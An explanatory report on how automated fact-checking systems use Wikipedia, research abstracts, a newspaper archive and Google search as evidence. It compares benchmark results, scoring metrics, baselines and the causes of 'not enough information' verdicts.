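# Web search, Wikipedia and specialist archives as evidence sources for automated claim verification

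## How does an automated claim checker use an evidence source?

An automated claim checker is a natural language processing program that takes a claim, usually one sentence, searches a collection of text for evidence, and gives the claim a verdict: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The collection is the checker's evidence source, also called a knowledge base, and can range from an encyclopedia to the whole searchable web. Much of the early work was meant for journalism, but researchers have since built checkers for medical advice, climate science and research findings.

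Finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. In textual entailment, a related task, the program receives the claim and the passage to judge it against. A claim checker has to find the passage first, and the claim may lack the words that would lead there. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." A sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes this claim, which doesn't mention Hawaii.

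For years, researchers paid little attention to the evidence source itself. A team would publish a set of claims with an evidence collection to check them against, and other teams would compete to build a better checker for that pair. In *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022) instead kept the same checker and changed the evidence collection.

### One claim, three steps

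Most checkers work in three steps, which *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists as document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification. This report calls them retrieval, evidence selection and verdict. Stammbach and colleagues open with the claim "The main greenhouse gas is water vapour", which shows why the source matters. It comes from a collection of climate claims, where annotators labelled it supported.

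The checker first retrieves documents by scoring every document in the source against the claim and keeping the five best matches. It then selects evidence by splitting those documents into sentences and scoring each one with a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on Wikipedia sentences that people had marked as evidence. The score, between 0 and 1, is roughly the probability that the sentence bears on the claim, and the checker keeps the five highest-scoring sentences. To reach a verdict, a second RoBERTa classifier takes the claim and the five sentences as one string of text and assigns a probability to each of the three labels.

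The checker had three sentences from Wikipedia. The first was only the title of a publication on water vapour in the climate system. The second stated that water, a potent greenhouse gas, heats the climate further once warming has begun, and the third listed water vapour among the main feedbacks that reinforce warming. None of them compares water vapour with the other greenhouse gases, and the checker returned "not enough information". With scientific abstracts as the source, the same checker had a sentence stating that water vapour is "the most abundant and powerful greenhouse gas in Earth's atmosphere", and returned "supported".

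The annotators and the program reached different verdicts from the same Wikipedia sentence about feedbacks. The program returned "not enough information", but the annotators marked the sentence as supporting the claim. Their votes are on Hugging Face's *climate fever* page, which hosts the climate claims. On a strict reading the program's verdict is easier to defend, because a feedback amplifies warming that something else started, and that does not make water vapour the main greenhouse gas. So a "not enough information" verdict depends on how strict the verdict step is as well as on what the source contains.

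The example probably doesn't come from running the whole checker on two sources, either. Hugging Face numbers the feedback sentence 107 in its article, but the Wikipedia copy in Stammbach and colleagues' main experiments contains only article introductions, which average about five sentences. An earlier program had picked sentences out of full articles to accompany the climate claims, and the example seems to use those. It still shows how different evidence affects the verdict step, but the effect of the source on the whole checker has to be judged from the experiments.

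A supported verdict also covers only the sentence as written. People often use the water vapour claim to suggest that carbon dioxide matters little, and a checker that checks one sentence at a time does not judge that inference. Science Feedback's *Water vapor is a greenhouse gas* rates a Facebook post incorrect for calling water vapour the main cause of recent warming, because the vapour leaves the atmosphere within days and temperature governs how much of it the air holds.

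### Notation, and what it holds fixed

Write x for the claim and B for the source. No model can read all of B at once, so the checker first draws a small amount of evidence from it, b(x, B), which covers both retrieval and evidence selection. The verdict is then

y(x, b(x, B)).

If the functions b and y stay the same and only B changes, any difference in the verdicts comes from the source. Stammbach and colleagues ran this experiment with six sets of claims and four sources, without retraining the checker for any of them. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) applied the same design to medical and health claims. Its checker keeps ten documents and then ten sentences, and chooses only between supported and refuted. Vladika and Matthes picked those numbers after trying values from 1 to 20.

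Using the same checker for every source can still favor some of them. The classifiers in Stammbach and colleagues' checker learned what evidence looks like from Wikipedia prose, so a source in another style may do worse with it than with a checker trained on that style. The comparison shows how well sources work with a given checker, which is often what a user with a ready-made checker wants to know, but it does not rank the sources independently of the checker.

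Systems also differ in how they rank documents. BM25 is a keyword formula that scores a document higher when it shares words with the claim, especially rare ones, and corrects for document length. Dense retrieval uses a language model to turn the claim and every document into lists of numbers, then ranks documents by how close their lists are to the claim's, so a paraphrase can match without sharing any words with the claim.

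BM25 and dense retrieval fail in different ways. For a claim about the protein TMEM27, Vladika and Matthes found that BM25 retrieved a paper on TMEM27, while dense retrieval returned one on a different protein, TMEM2. For a claim about the "tumorsupressing" effects of a gene, dense retrieval found an abstract mentioning tumour suppressor defects, although that exact phrase was not in the claim.

### Four kinds of source and how a program reaches them

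A claim checker searches Wikipedia through an index. Researchers download a dump, which is a dated copy of the encyclopedia's full text, and build the index on their own machines. Thorne and colleagues used the June 2017 dump and kept only the introductions of articles. Stammbach and colleagues reused that 2017 text, about 5.4 million introductions, while Vladika and Matthes used the dump from May 20, 2023, with 6.6 million articles. The method has hardly changed since. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a checker that searches some seven million Wikipedia articles through Elasticsearch, a widely used search program.

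Research abstracts are the second kind. The usual choice in medicine is PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The US National Library of Medicine releases PubMed's abstracts as a file called MEDLINE, which it updates once a year. Vladika and Matthes kept 20.6 million of the 33.4 million entries in the 2022 file, dropping papers that were not in English or had a missing or unfinished abstract. To cover all fields of science, Stammbach and colleagues collected about 77 million abstracts from papers published between 1990 and 2020. About 61 million came from the publisher Elsevier's Scopus database, and the rest from the registry CrossRef and the Semantic Scholar project.

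The third evidence source is a newspaper archive. Stammbach and colleagues crawled the New York Times website and stored nearly two million full articles from January 2000 to March 2021.

In these three cases the researchers hold the text and choose the ranking formula. If they keep the same copy and the same index, the same claim will retrieve the same documents next year. Other teams can repeat the search only if they can get the text. They can download a Wikipedia dump or a MEDLINE file, but they would need their own access to Scopus or the New York Times. Any description of the experiment should give the date of the copy, since a checker that searches a 2017 copy of Wikipedia cannot find evidence about 2020.

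With the fourth kind, a web search engine, the program sends the claim to a search API, a service that accepts queries from software. It gets back a ranked list of results, each with a title, a link and a snippet, the short extract shown under a search result. Both teams used Google's service, described in *Custom Search JSON API*. Here Google ranks the results by a method that researchers can't inspect or freeze, and the pages behind the links change or vanish, so the same query may return different evidence a month later.

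Google has also closed the service itself to new customers and will shut it down on January 1, 2027. According to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, customers who want to search the whole web after that date must ask the company about a different product. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the published experiments with the service they used.

When B is the web, Google's ranking replaces BM25 or dense retrieval, so b changes along with B. Stammbach and colleagues took ten Google results instead of five documents because snippets are short, though five snippets gave nearly identical results. They picked evidence sentences from the snippets alone. Vladika and Matthes skipped evidence selection for Google and passed the ten snippets straight to the verdict step. A score for "Google" in either paper therefore reflects the web, Google's ranking and the snippet format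 together, and neither experiment can separate their effects.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark here is a set of claims with known verdicts. Six of them recur in the comparisons of sources:

- FEVER: 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, with evidence from the introductions of Wikipedia articles.
- SciFact, from Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*: 1,409 scientific claims that trained annotators wrote from citation sentences in research papers, with 5,183 abstracts to check them against.
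- Climate-FEVER, from Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020), in *CLIMATE-FEVER*: 1,535 climate claims from the internet, the water vapour claim among them, each with five Wikipedia sentences that annotators labelled.
- HealthFC: 750 claims from users' questions about everyday health, which medical experts checked against clinical trials and systematic reviews.
- CoVERT: 300 claims from Twitter that one thing causes another in health or medicine, many of them in informal language.
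- AVeriTeC, from Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*: 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, with evidence from the open web and a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

Some known verdicts are less reliable than others, and some already depend on a particular evidence source. In Climate-FEVER, a claim counts as supported if annotators judged that at least one of its five Wikipedia sentences supports it and none refutes it. If no sentence does either, the label is "not enough information", even if the scientific literature settles the claim. A checker that finds a good abstract for such a claim and returns "supported" is therefore marked wrong. Diggelmann and colleagues also measured agreement between their annotators on single sentences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.334, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

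### How researchers score the verdicts

Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. The other common measures apply to one label at a time, usually "supported". Precision is the share of claims labelled supported that are in fact supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker labels as such. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low.

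Suppose a benchmark has 100 claims, 60 supported and 40 refuted. A checker labels 50 claims as supported, 45 of them correctly, and the other 50 as refuted, 35 of them correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (45 + 35) / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | 45 / 50 | 90% |
| Recall | 45 / 60 | 75% |
| F1 | 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75) | 82% |

F1 can overstate how well a checker works when most claims in the benchmark are true. Vladika and Matthes tested on 264 CoVERT claims, of which 198 are supported. A program that answered "supported" every time, without reading any evidence, would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 85.7%. Their checker reached an F1 of 83.4% with evidence that annotators had picked by hand. A gap of two or three points between sources on that benchmark may reflect little more than how readily the checker answers "supported",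 so precision and recall are worth reading alongside F1.

Accuracy counts abstaining on a true claim (a "not enough information" verdict) and calling that claim refuted as equal mistakes, though the second is much worse for a reader. On FEVER, whose test claims are split evenly among the three labels, a checker that always abstained would still score 33%.

Thorne and colleagues added a stricter test, which counts a supported or refuted verdict as correct only if the checker also returns the right evidence sentences. Their first checker got 50.91% of verdicts right, but only 31.87% under the stricter test. Most comparisons between sources cannot use this test. Stammbach and colleagues dropped it because nobody had marked the correct sentences in 77 million abstracts or two decades of newspaper articles, so their scores count a right verdict as a success even if it rests on an irrelevant sentence.

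## Which source leads to the most accurate verdicts?

The most accurate source depends on the type of claim and on the program checking it. In the broadest comparison, a checker got more claims right on average when it searched Google than when it used Wikipedia, research abstracts or a newspaper archive. However, abstracts did better than Google on claims from research papers, and Google's average lead disappeared when the researchers used a different checker. Many of the scores are also low, and a program that reads no evidence and gives every claim the same label often does as well or better.

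### Six sets of claims

Stammbach and colleagues ran their fixed checker, whose verdict model dates from 2020, on FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and three other datasets. One of those three has 70 statements from the 2016 US presidential and vice-presidential debates, each either true or false. Another has 930 claims derived from search-engine queries. The third, Fool Me Twice, has 1,169 claims from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims that are hard to verify.

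The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. In the "no evidence" column, the checker saw only the claim and nearly always answered "not enough information". The last column, calculated from the label counts, is the score a program would get by giving every claim the most common label in the set.

| Claims | Wikipedia | Abstracts | New York Times | Google | No evidence | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
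| FEVER | 74 | 47 | 55 | 72 | 38 | 33 |
| SciFact | 39 | 60 | 39 | 50 | 38 | 41 |
| Climate-FEVER | 43 | 45 | 43 | 36 | 34 | 47 |
| Debates | 1 | 1 | 10 | 26 | 0 | 69 |
| Search queries | 38 | 31 | 36 | 61 | 14 | 58 |
| Fool Me Twice | 24 | 9 | 16 | 40 | 0 | 51 |
| Average | 37 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 21 | 50 |

Wikipedia's first place on FEVER is unsurprising because annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia and the checker's classifiers were trained on them. Its two-point lead over Google is within the margin of error, about two points either way for each score. Part of Google's score also came from Wikipedia pages. When Stammbach and colleagues examined examples by hand, they found that the search had often returned the Wikipedia page needed to verify or refute the claim.

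On SciFact, evidence from Wikipedia and the New York Times barely helped the checker, which scored 39% with it and 38% with no evidence. Abstracts raised the score to 60%, about the same as baseline systems that, unlike this checker, had trained on SciFact claims. With only 300 claims, the margin of error is over five points either way, so the ten-point lead of abstracts over Google is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

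On the search-query claims, the web does much better than Wikipedia, 61% against 38%. Stammbach and colleagues suspect that wording explains the gap. People type search queries in plain English, which BM25 may fail to match to the more specialised prose of an encyclopedia, a journal or a newspaper, while the web has plenty of pages in plain English.

Google leads Wikipedia by ten points in the bottom row, but that row gives the 70 debate statements as much weight as the 2,000 FEVER claims. When each of the 5,850 claims counts equally, Google scores roughly 54% and Wikipedia roughly 48%.

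The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which averages 50%, better than any single source. No source matched this baseline on Climate-FEVER, the debates or Fool Me Twice, and Google beat it by about three points on the search queries. Sources beat it by a wide margin only on FEVER and SciFact. The comparison is a little unfair to the checker, because most of its mistakes were abstentions, and a program that calls everything "supported" is useless to a reader. Still, when every source averages below a constant answer, ranking them gives little guidance on which to use.

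The debates are the worst case. Google scored highest there with 26%, but the checker called about three quarters of the statements supported. It therefore got most of the true statements right, but it labelled roughly 34 of the 48 false ones as supported and identified none as false. Perhaps the search returned pages that repeated what the candidate had said.

Stammbach and colleagues also tested the sources on three sets of claims from journalism but left them out of the main results, because many of the claims make no sense on their own (one reads "Raw Milk Straight from the Cow"). They concluded that all sources did about equally badly. This holds for the claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, where every source scored between 19% and 21%, but not for PubHealth, a set of public health claims, where Google reached 43% and the other sources between 19% and 23%. On MultiFC, which gathers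 claims from many fact-checking sites, Google got 29% and the checker without evidence got 44%.

### The same sources with another checker

Stammbach and colleagues repeated the main experiment with KGAT, a 2020 system also trained on FEVER, to see whether the results depended on their checker.

| Claims | Wikipedia | Abstracts | New York Times | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 64 | 52 | 57 | 34 |
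| SciFact | 41 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| Climate-FEVER | 43 | 44 | 44 | 35 |
| Debates | 16 | 6 | 26 | 31 |
| Search queries | 44 | 30 | 41 | 47 |
| Fool Me Twice | 40 | 16 | 28 | 36 |
| Average | 41 | 32 | 39 | 38 |

Google drops from 72% to 34% on FEVER, the score a program would get by giving every claim the same label. Its average falls below Wikipedia's and just below the newspaper's. On SciFact, abstracts no longer lead Google, and on Fool Me Twice, Wikipedia overtakes Google.

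Stammbach and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.68 between the two sets of results and take it as a sign that their findings apply to other systems. But some claim sets are harder than others for any checker, which raises the correlation even if the order of the sources changes within a set. Within each claim set, the order partly holds. Wikipedia stays first on FEVER, abstracts are first or tied for first on SciFact, and Google stays first on the debates and the search queries, though its lead over Wikipedia on the queries shrinks from 23 points to 3.

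Google's poor result on FEVER probably has more to do with KGAT than with the web. If Google returned the right Wikipedia page for one checker, it should have done so for the other. Snippets are clipped and run together, and a classifier trained on whole Wikipedia sentences may classify them less accurately. Anyone who adds web search to an older checker could have the same problem.

### Health claims and the program that always says yes

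In their health experiment, Vladika and Matthes compared PubMed, Wikipedia and Google using a newer verdict model, DeBERTa-v3 from 2021, without training it further. They took claims from SciFact, HealthFC, CoVERT and PubMedQA, leaving out every claim labelled "not enough information". The PubMedQA claims come from the abstracts of biomedical papers.

The table gives F1 for the label "supported". Where there are two figures, the first is for BM25 retrieval and the second is for dense retrieval. The annotated evidence column gives the verdict model's score when it uses the passages that came with the benchmark.

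| Claims | Always "supported" | Annotated evidence | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (693) | 79.4 | 82.8 | 76.1 / 76.8 | 74.8 / 75.4 | 82.7 |
| PubMedQA (890) | 76.6 | 77.3 | 70.3 / 74.5 | 73.1 / 73.2 | 78.5 |
| HealthFC (327) | 76.4 | 81.9 | 69.7 / 72.0 | 73.1 / 76.5 | 74.5 |
| CoVERT (264) | 85.7 | 83.4 | 79.5 / 76.2 | 75.2 / 82.5 | 72.3 |

Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed suits specialised biomedical claims and Wikipedia suits everyday health questions. In their figures for the two sets of claims from ordinary users, Google beat PubMed on HealthFC but had the lowest score of all on CoVERT, although they write that it beat PubMed on both.

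The "always supported" column was added here, calculated from their label counts with the same formula that gave 85.7% for CoVERT. If a share p of the claims is true, answering "supported" every time gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). In SciFact, 456 of the 693 claims are true, so p is 0.658 and F1 is 79.4%.

Only three of the 20 scores based on retrieved evidence are higher than the score for always giving the same answer. Two are Google's scores on SciFact and PubMedQA, whose claims come from published abstracts, so the search could find the original sentence. The third is for Wikipedia with dense retrieval on HealthFC, and it is higher by a tenth of a point.

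F1 for the supported label alone does not show how well a checker handles false claims, which matter most to a fact-checker. That can be calculated from the published precision, recall and label counts. With Google as the source on HealthFC, recall was 92.6%, so the checker found about 187 of the 202 true claims. Precision was 62.3%, so it labelled about 300 claims supported, including about 113 false ones. It therefore caught about 12 of the 125 false claims. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 62% for labelling every claim supported.

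The same sum for every row gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Claims | Always "supported" | Annotated evidence | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 66 | 76 | 70 / 68 | 63 / 64 | 75 |
| PubMedQA | 62 | 71 | 63 / 64 | 62 / 64 | 68 |
| HealthFC | 62 | 77 | 58 / 59 | 60 / 65 | 61 |
| CoVERT | 75 | 74 | 68 / 64 | 61 / 72 | 61 |

The contrast between PubMed and Wikipedia is clearer here than in the F1 scores. On SciFact, PubMed is six points ahead of Wikipedia and above the constant answer, although the F1 scores differ by little more than a point. On HealthFC, Wikipedia is six points ahead and PubMed is below the constant answer. The two sources are level on PubMedQA. The CoVERT results with this verdict model can't be used to rank the sources.

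The conclusion about specialised and everyday claims has limited support, from one data set for each type. Each figure comes from a single run, and with 327 claims the margin of error is about five points either way. The checker would have caught about 84 of HealthFC's 125 false claims with the annotated evidence, but it caught between 12 and 30 with evidence from any of the three sources.

### Language models as judges

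The classifiers in the two experiments above learned to give a two-way or three-way verdict from training examples. *Contradiction to Consensus* instead used five general language models from 2024, with no extra training for the task: Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (405 billion), Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral-Large. Each model received a claim with sentences from Wikipedia, PubMed or Google and had to answer, with a single letter, whether the sentences entailed the claim.

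The four benchmarks are LIAR, PubHealth, and the previously mentioned SciFact and AVeriTeC. LIAR has about 12,800 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with six labels from "true" to "pants on fire". PubHealth, on which Google did well in Stammbach and colleagues' tests, has four labels here. The table shows the five models' average accuracy for each source, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

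| Claims | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 42 (39–45) | 59 (57–60) | 58 (55–59) |
| AVeriTeC | 32 (24–42) | 22 (15–31) | 40 (36–45) |
| LIAR | 22 (21–24) | 21 (20–22) | 39 (38–40) |
| PubHealth | 29 (18–42) | 27 (17–43) | 49 (45–54) |

Google led to the most accurate verdicts for every model on AVeriTeC, LIAR and PubHealth. On SciFact, the two Llama models did better with PubMed and the other three with Google. Mistral's figures for Wikipedia on LIAR are identical to Qwen's to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the sources.

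Each SciFact score corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 300, so these are probably the same 300 claims that Stammbach and colleagues used. If so, the scores changed surprisingly little over four years of progress in verdict models. Their 2020 checker got 60% with scientific abstracts and 39% with Wikipedia, and the models of 2024 averaged 59% and 42%. Only the Google score moved much, from 50% to 58%. The agreement between two such different verdict steps is the best evidence that the source itself matters on SciFact.

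*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labelled "refuted". If the test claims have a similar mix, a program that always answers "refuted" would score close to 60%. The best of the 15 results, Phi-4 with Google, was 45%.

The models look better on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Always answering "refuted" scores about 75% on that label and zero on the other three, or 19% overall. The five models scored between 29% and 33% with Google and between 23% and 31% with Wikipedia. With PubMed, three of the five fell below 19%, as one would expect from a medical archive when most of the claims are political.

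The low accuracies may come from the question the models were asked as much as from the evidence. Usmanova and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AVeriTeC, but let it reason step by step before giving a verdict. It got 64% right from the claim alone and 71% with passages that BM25 found in the benchmark's own web documents. The similar model in *Contradiction to Consensus* got 38% with Google's results. The Llama versions differ, and the test claims may too, but a gap that large suggests that asking for a one-letter answer about entailment lowered the models' accuracy.

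A second test, on political claims, used a more active program. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined a language model without internet access with a separate search tool. The language model reads the statement and writes a search query, and the tool runs the search and returns a summary. The language model then either asks for more information or decides whether the statement is true or false. They tested this agent on 588 PolitiFact statements from LIAR-New, a newer collection than LIAR, and scored it by macro F1.

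Search raised the score of GPT-4 (January 2024 version) from 58.9% to 71.7%, Claude 3 Haiku's from 64.1% to 71.3% and GPT-3.5's from 59.3% to 64.7%. Vicuna, which wrote the weakest search queries, dropped by one point. Nearly all of GPT-4's gain was on true statements, where its F1 rose from 24% to 52%. Of the 588 statements, 495 are false, and without search GPT-4 did about as well on these as a program that labels every statement false.

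Tian and colleagues then gave the GPT-3.5 agent a local copy of Wikipedia to search instead of the web. It scored between 49% and 50%, depending on the set-up, compared with 59% with no search and 60% using DuckDuckGo with PolitiFact blocked. On these claims, searching Wikipedia lowered GPT-3.5's score, and this web search raised it by only one point. The same web search raised GPT-4's score by eight points.

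On FEVER, GPT-4 scored 93.3% without the agent's search and 93.7% with it. On FEVER-v2, a harder version of the benchmark, search lowered GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 71.0%. Tian and colleagues think the claims are simple and that the models had very likely read Wikipedia in training. A large language model given no evidence answers from memory, whereas the 2020 RoBERTa checker almost always abstained. Any source may therefore add little on claims that come from Wikipedia.

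### Evidence for stronger models

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison that tests a frontier model's verdicts with Wikipedia, research abstracts and web results separately. The closest experiments keep the type of source the same and vary the quality of the evidence.

Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than any in the comparisons above, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 claims from ClimateCheck, a set of social media posts about climate to check against scientific abstracts. They kept the prompt the same and varied the evidence. The model got 51 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims right from the claim alone, 24 with passages retrieved from the benchmark's web documents by TF-IDF (an older relative of BM25), and 55 with the annotated evidence. On ClimateCheck, it got 38, 33 and 39 of the 55 claims right under the same three conditions.

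The samples are small, but the drop from 51 correct verdicts without evidence to 24 with it is too large to be chance. The retrieval step gave the model only three passages, and a model that has to judge by the evidence it is given will probably answer "not enough information" when those passages are irrelevant. Letting the model request a second round of search raised the score to 30 of 63. The high score without evidence is also a doubtful measure of checking, because fact-checkers had published verdicts on all the AVeriTeC claims by 2023 and the model may well have seen some of them in training.

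The 49-point gap between retrieved and annotated evidence is much wider than any gap between Google and Wikipedia in the older comparisons. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) also found a wide gap in biomedicine. Classifiers averaged 0.547 from the claim alone, 0.386 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed and 0.692 with annotated evidence. Language models that returned only a label scored 0.331 without abstracts, 0.343 with retrieved ones and 0.648 with annotated ones. PubMed is the obvious archive for these claims, yet searching it raised the language models' scores by only about a point and lowered the classifiers' by 16.

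When a system checks political claims, the evidence it gets from the web depends on the model that does the searching, so the web is hardly a single source. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), OpenAI's GPT models improved substantially when they could search, and they often cited PolitiFact or other credible sites. Google's Gemini models seldom found any relevant page. Giving the models evidence that the researchers had selected for each claim raised macro F1 by 233% on average.

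The evidence source can even change which system looks best. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares training methods meant to make language models state fewer falsehoods. It uses the same verifier to check claims from model-written biographies against a web search and against the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Two of the training methods, FactGRPO and FLAME, scored below the original model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia.

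## Which claims can each source settle?

Wikipedia covers well-known people and everyday health questions, research abstracts cover specialised science, and the web covers obscure subjects and recent events that the other two miss. None of the three can settle every claim. A "not enough information" verdict may mean that the source lacks the evidence, or that the checker overlooked or misread it.

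Abstaining on a claim that is true or false is by far the most common mistake. Stammbach and colleagues added up their main checker's results across all six sets of claims and all four sources. The table gives the totals per 100 checks, with the known labels in the rows and the checker's verdicts in the columns.

| Known label | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 16 | 1 | 27 |
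| Refuted | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Not enough information | 3 | 2 | 19 |

The checker abstained on 47 true or false claims and gave a verdict on 29 others, confusing supported with refuted on only 3 of them. Stammbach and colleagues find this reassuring, since a checker without the facts should abstain. But each claim counts equally in the table, so FEVER and Climate-FEVER make up 58% of it. The 70 debate statements have little effect on the totals, and the checker with Google labelled most of the false statements among them as supported.

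### Three reasons for an unsettled claim

An abstention can result from any of three problems, which the table doesn't distinguish. The source may lack the fact, retrieval or evidence selection may miss it, or the verdict model may misread the right passage. The first problem calls for another source, the second for a better search, and the third for a better verdict model.

A missed fact can also lead to a wrong verdict. Vladika and Matthes give the example "Can regular intake of vitamin C prevent colds?", which medical experts answered no. The checker returned "refuted" when it used a Wikipedia sentence about a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of trials), which found that taking a gram or more a day does not make colds less common. It returned "supported" when it used a PubMed sentence on how vitamin C affects the length and severity of colds. The PubMed sentence comes from a 2013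 Cochrane review, very probably the one that the Wikipedia article cites, so PubMed did hold the refuting fact and the checker picked the wrong sentence.

Separating the three reasons requires knowing where the evidence is and following it through each step. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* with 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a successor to FEVER with claims written to defeat checkers. They first gave their checker tiny collections that held only annotated evidence: 46 passages for the FEVER claims, 52 for the FEVER 2.0 claims, and the annotators' own questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The search could hardly fail, yet the checker returned "not enough information" for 34 true or false claims. For 33 of these, the complete annotated evidence had reached the verdict model.

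In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself abstained. For example, one passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the model did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. That is reasonable, since a film can be both.

In the other 18 cases, the model gave a verdict and the program replaced it with an abstention. Pavlíček and colleagues had added rules that do this when the model's own notes on the passages don't back the verdict. For example, one claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have done for the country. The model had the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

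How often a checker abstains also depends on the model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages for each of the 293 claims, 215 of which are true or false. The models abstained on between 17 and 82 of those 215. The smallest of three Qwen models, with 9 billion parameters, abstained on the fewest, 17, while the largest, with 122 billion, abstained on 28. Some of these abstentions may be correct, because nobody checked whether every set of passages was sufficient.

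### "Not enough information" describes a claim and a source together

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the source a checker searches, but whether it should be labelled "not enough information" does. FEVER gives this label to "Ashley Cole plays the tuba", a claim about an English footballer, because annotators found nothing in the 2017 copy of Wikipedia that settles it. An interview on the web might settle it, but a checker that used the interview would have its correct verdict marked wrong, as on Climate-FEVER. A third of FEVER's test claims have this label, so a checker that correctly settled every claim from a fuller source would score only 67%.

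SciFact labels a claim as lacking evidence when the benchmark's own 5,183 abstracts contain none for it, but Stammbach and colleagues searched 77 million abstracts. Of every 100 SciFact claims, 37 have this label. The checker judged 4 of those 37 supported or refuted when it used Wikipedia, and 15 when it used the 77 million abstracts. Some of those 15 verdicts may be correct but counted as mistakes, and in others the checker may have read too much into an abstract. If all 15 were correct, the checker's accuracy with abstracts would be 75% instead of 60%.

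On FEVER, the "not enough information" label seems to have put Google at little disadvantage. Per 100 claims, the checker gave a verdict on 10 with that label when it searched Wikipedia, and on roughly 11 when it searched Google. The 2020 checker was perhaps too cautious to give such verdicts often.

Vladika and Matthes left out all claims labelled "not enough information" because the benchmarks define the label differently. In HealthFC it means that no clinical trial gives a conclusive answer, so searching a larger collection would not change it. Leaving these claims out makes the benchmarks comparable, but it forces the checker to choose between supported and refuted even if none of its ten sentences bears on the claim. When PubMed lacks the relevant evidence, the verdict is therefore either wrong or correct by chance.

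### Little-known people and places

The best evidence on obscure subjects comes from research on long answers written by language models. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a score for model-written biographies. They split a biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and count how many of them a chosen source supports. For a biography y with a set of facts A(y), and a source C, the score is

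f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(y)).

The model's score is the average over all its biographies, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues used English Wikipedia as C and made the score relative to it because people disagree about which sources to trust.

Human annotators gave ChatGPT an average score of 58%, but its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. This could be because ChatGPT makes more mistakes about obscure people or because Wikipedia has less information about them. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts about rarely mentioned people and found support for three, including Hibo Wardere's memoir, which was on Google Books but not in Wikipedia. This suggests that most of the fall came from ChatGPT's mistakes. With only 30 facts, though, the true share of unsupported facts that are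 correct but missing from Wikipedia could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Everyone in the sample also had a Wikipedia article, so the check doesn't cover people without one.

A much larger test points to bigger gaps. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following links to new subjects. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects. For those, it supported 68.4% of the model's claims and refuted 1.2%, and the other 30.5% could not be checked. Saeed and Razniewski note that Wikipedia is known to favour the West, cover fewer women than men, and have less on the Global South. For subjects without a Wikipedia article, they searched 133 selected websites, such as government sites and academic publishers. These supported 57.6% of the claims about subjects for which the search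 found usable pages.

In a companion article, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), the supported share falls from 94% to 56% as the links lead further from the starting point, while the refuted share stays below 2%. The article is too generous to the model when it concludes that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that outside evidence doesn't reach what the model knows. If a model invents a detail about an obscure subject, there will usually be no page to contradict it. Min and colleagues searched the web for such details and failed to find 27 out of 30, although the model they tested, ChatGPT in 2023, was much weaker than GPT-5-mini.

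### Wikipedia or Google for checking long answers

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator from 2024, splits an answer into single facts and looks them up on Google. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as using GPT-3.5 to check the facts and Serper, a search API for Google results, to run the queries. SAFE also rewrites each fact to make sense on its own and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. Its test questions, called LongFact, cover open topics, not just biographies.

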